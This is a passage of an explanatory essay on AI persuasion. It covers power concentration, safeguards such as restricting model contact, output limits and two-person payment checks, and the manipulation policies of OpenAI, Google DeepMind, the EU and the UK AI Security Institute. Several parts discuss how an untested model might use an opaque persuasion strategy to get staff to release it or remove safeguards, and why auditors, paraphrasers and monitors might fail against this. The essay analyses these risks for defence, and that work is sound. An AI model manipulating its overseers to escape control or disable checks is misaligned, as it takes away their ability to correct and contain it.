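Many contests for power are won partly by persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the outcome could come to depend on access to the most capable AI, so that a campaign or lobbying firm with a better model could beat a rival with a stronger case. More hopefully, in a passage Clark quotes, they suggest that persuasive AI, if it became cheap, could help people who represent themselves in court, small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents.

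Cheap persuasion by language models helps people most when their audience has to listen. A litigant without a lawyer could gain a lot because the judge must hear the case, while a small charity would gain much less if nobody opened its chatbot.

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expect AI to shift persuasive power towards those with AI experts, money and personal data. Their argument about data looks weaker now that experiments have found small gains from personalisation. Expertise may also matter less than they expected, since post-training can make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

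That leaves access to an audience, which is hard to copy. A company whose chatbot moves each of 50 million users by only 3 points has 125 times the total influence of a campaign whose model moves 100,000 people by 12. The company could also start persuading its users with one change to the chatbot's instructions. Burtell and Woodside worry that opinion could change faster than political institutions are prepared for, because a persuader that talks to millions of people directly doesn't have to wait for them to persuade each other.

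Governments could restrict who uses persuasive AI, but that would also shift power. Burtell and Woodside point out that a law keeping companies from using it might give states and criminals the advantage. Clark similarly argues that a free market would make advertising much more effective, while a government monopoly could help an authoritarian regime stay in power.

An opaque strategy could concentrate power further, because rivals who read the conversations would not see why they worked and so could not easily copy the method. If the limit on AI persuasion is low, it would change the balance of power much less, except in close contests.

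### Keeping a model away from people

The surest protection against an opaque strategy is to prevent the model from talking to anyone who could do serious harm on its behalf. A developer could, for example, restrict an untested model to work that a machine can check, such as formal mathematical proofs, so that nobody has to read the model's explanations.

A narrow channel also limits the strategies a model can use. A model can send only 2²⁰, or about a million, different messages with 20 yes-or-no answers, but 10⁸⁰⁰ with 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Ordinary text is therefore a very wide channel, and some gatekeepers in the AI-box games gave in even though they saw only text.

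Reading the conversations afterwards is a poor substitute, because words that can persuade a gatekeeper may also persuade the auditor. A developer could have a second model paraphrase everything before a person reads it. Paraphrasing would probably defeat a strategy that relied on exact wording, but the dull story about a bus might work just as well reworded.

Requiring several people to agree helps only if they have different weaknesses. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30 per cent chance of giving in, all three will do so 2.7 per cent of the time. But most people see the same optical illusions, and if an opaque strategy worked as widely, a second or third reviewer would add almost no protection.

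Limiting contact makes a model much less useful, because it can't advise anyone. A company might accept that while it tests a new model, but not for a product that exists to talk to the public. The safeguard is also hard to test, because nobody has an incomprehensible strategy to try against it. Researchers could at least measure how much less successful skilled human persuaders are when their channels of communication are narrower.

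### Limiting how much a model writes

A limit on length and speed removed the models' lead over coached debaters, so it is among the better-tested safeguards against ordinary gains in persuasion. But the limited models still matched the debaters' effect of 9.7 points, which was about 70 per cent of the unlimited models' effect.

The limit also doesn't reduce the number of conversations, because a model that takes 92 seconds over each reply can still talk to a million people at once. Preventing mass influence would require limiting how many people a model tries to persuade.

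Chatbot companies have little reason to impose either limit. Users want quick, full answers, and longer conversations can be good for business. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft originally created in Asia. Its developers designed it to maximise the number of exchanges per session and reported an average of 23, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

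A government could require a limit for political conversations only, but companies would have to decide which conversations count as political. A campaign could also avoid the rule by running a small open model on its own computers.

Users would lose useful information too. With the limit, the models made about 25 fewer factual claims per conversation. If 80 per cent of the claims were accurate in both cases, a user would see about 20 fewer true claims and five fewer false ones. That would leave someone trying to understand a pension reform worse off, though less so if the model mentions only facts that support one side.

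Using accuracy checks to remove false claims probably would not make models much less persuasive, because accurate claims seem to persuade about as well as inaccurate ones, but people would hear fewer falsehoods. The checks can also miss information that a model leaves out. A rival model that argues the other side can supply that information, as the experiments on debate suggest, provided that people read both models' arguments and the models do not share a bias.

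Disclosure takes little effort, but the British experiment described earlier suggests that showing people a chatbot's instructions helps much more than labelling it as an AI. A law could require companies to publish the instructions of any chatbot that promotes a product or a cause. Covert operators would ignore the law, but ordinary advertisers would take a risk by breaking it.

Public education looks like a weaker defence, because knowing more about an issue helped listeners only slightly. In the expert experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

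Burtell and Woodside considered bans, rules that make AI systems identify themselves, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be airtight. Safeguards don't have to be airtight if persuasion improves only through better wording, information and personalisation. If published instructions halve the effect of a campaign and a rival source halves it again, a quarter of the effect remains, which may be too little to change most elections. Such partial measures would do much less against an incomprehensible strategy that needs to succeed only once.

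### Protecting money and access

If there is a low limit to what talk can achieve, the most useful safeguards are ones that banks and laboratories already use. For example, a bank may require a second employee to phone the customer on a number already on file before approving any large payment. A fraudster who can imitate the customer's voice perfectly will still fail, because the bank calls the real customer.

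This rule doesn't depend on anyone's ability to resist persuasion, so it also gives some protection if one of the other views is right. An employee whom a model has completely persuaded still can't make the payment alone. Organisations can also replace secrets that people might reveal, such as passwords, with objects they can't give away in a chat, such as physical security keys.

The rule fails if the second employee asks the same AI whether the payment looks genuine. It also delays honest customers. If the bank checks 10,000 honest payments for every fraud it stops, and each check takes half an hour, customers wait a total of 5,000 hours per fraud. That may be worthwhile for million-pound payments but not for groceries.

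These controls offer little protection against influence on public opinion, because a vote doesn't need a second person's approval. A society that prepared only for fraud and hacking would be badly exposed if ordinary persuasion proved more powerful than the sceptics expect.

### OpenAI's changing policy

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion when the company dropped the category in April 2025.

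Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company does not track persuasion under this framework and instead handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations.

Whether persuasion meets the last criterion depends partly on which view is right. People can often reverse a gradual change in public opinion. But if an opaque strategy could get someone to release a dangerous model after one conversation, the harm might be immediate and permanent.

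Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI no longer listed persuasion even as a research category, its label for possible severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

OpenAI again treated harmful manipulation as a risk in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the EU's code of practice and a Californian law. The document defines harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks it covers, but none for manipulation. OpenAI does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be, and thinks that monitoring after release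 is often a better safeguard than testing beforehand.

This did not make persuasion a tracked category again, because OpenAI kept its separate Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

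OpenAI's approach seems to assume that the main danger is people misusing its models for ordinary persuasion. Investigators can look for groups of accounts that push the same message, for example, but they are less likely to notice harm that builds up through many unconnected conversations. The only figures in the document's definition of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a million users each lost $2,000 after following slanted investment advice, the losses would total $2 billion, but there might be no single incident to report.

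If incomprehensible strategies exist, monitoring after release could start too late, because the most dangerous conversations might be between an unreleased model and OpenAI's own staff. The company's tiers for loss of control cover models that deceive people and evade monitoring, but none mentions persuading an employee to remove a safeguard. If the ceiling on persuasion is low, it would be reasonable to leave persuasion to misuse investigators, as long as they also look for fraud.

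### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. In the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), a model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

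Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse by people, not as something a model might do for its own ends. It recommends the same security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that could greatly help cyberattackers, but less than for one that could automate AI research. The company reasons that manipulation would do harm more slowly and that society could defend itself. This reasoning fits well if models persuade through better wording, information and personalisation, but it would not hold for an incomprehensible strategy that worked in a single conversation.

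Google DeepMind's tests are also consistent with the view that models become more persuasive through better wording, information and personalisation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative methods it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly better than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative tactics more often.

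A test of this size could easily miss gradual growth in persuasiveness. Suppose 421 people, the number in the report's chatbot condition, talk to each of two models, and opinions vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. The test would have about an even chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points, which is how much more persuasive a newer version of GPT-4o was than an older one in the British experiments. Several such increases in a row could go undetected, so the company should compare new models with much older ones as well as with their immediate predecessors.

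*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a larger project, in which Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. A model's success in one area did not predict its success in another, and the models were least effective on health. So a model that can't change which supplements people prefer might still influence their investments. The company plans to study audio, video and models that can act as agents, which would bring its tests closer to the dangers sceptics expect.

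Google DeepMind was still assessing manipulation with help from outside testers in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). But trials that compare average effects could miss a method that works on very few people, and researchers who count known manipulative tactics could miss an unfamiliar one.

### The EU code and the UK's tests

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. Its definition covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it could apply to a short conversation with one important person as well as to mass persuasion.

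In practice, how companies test for the risk matters more than how it is defined. OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring, while Google DeepMind runs trials with people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation. Other researchers measure how well models persuade other models, as in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). Such tests are easy to repeat, but they can't reveal a weakness that only people have.

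The UK AI Security Institute has put more effort into trials with people. Its researchers helped run the large British experiments on political persuasion, and by December 2025 its studies of AI influence had involved nearly 100,000 participants. Gausen says the team considers randomised trials the best method because influence depends on the listener, the setting and the length of contact as well as on what the model writes.

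In one of these trials, 3,500 people talked to models over a month. The researchers varied how strongly the models encouraged people to treat them as companions. People came to want more of this companionship even as they enjoyed it less, and they grew most attached to models that encouraged it only moderately. A company that tracked only satisfaction ratings might therefore think people were growing less attached to its chatbot when they were becoming more dependent on it.

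The institute's work mostly suits a world in which persuasion improves only in ordinary ways, but Gausen also describes human influence as a weak link in other dangers, such as the theft of a model. Average effects on thousands of volunteers are weak evidence of whether a model could persuade the one employee guarding against such a theft. The institute could test this by asking trained staff to protect something under realistic rules, with a real penalty for giving in. Human experts and models could then try to persuade the staff to give in, first by talking alone and later with money and forged documents too. If the models succeeded only with money and documents, that would support the sceptics. If they succeeded by talking alone, experienced persuaders could read the transcripts and try to explain how.
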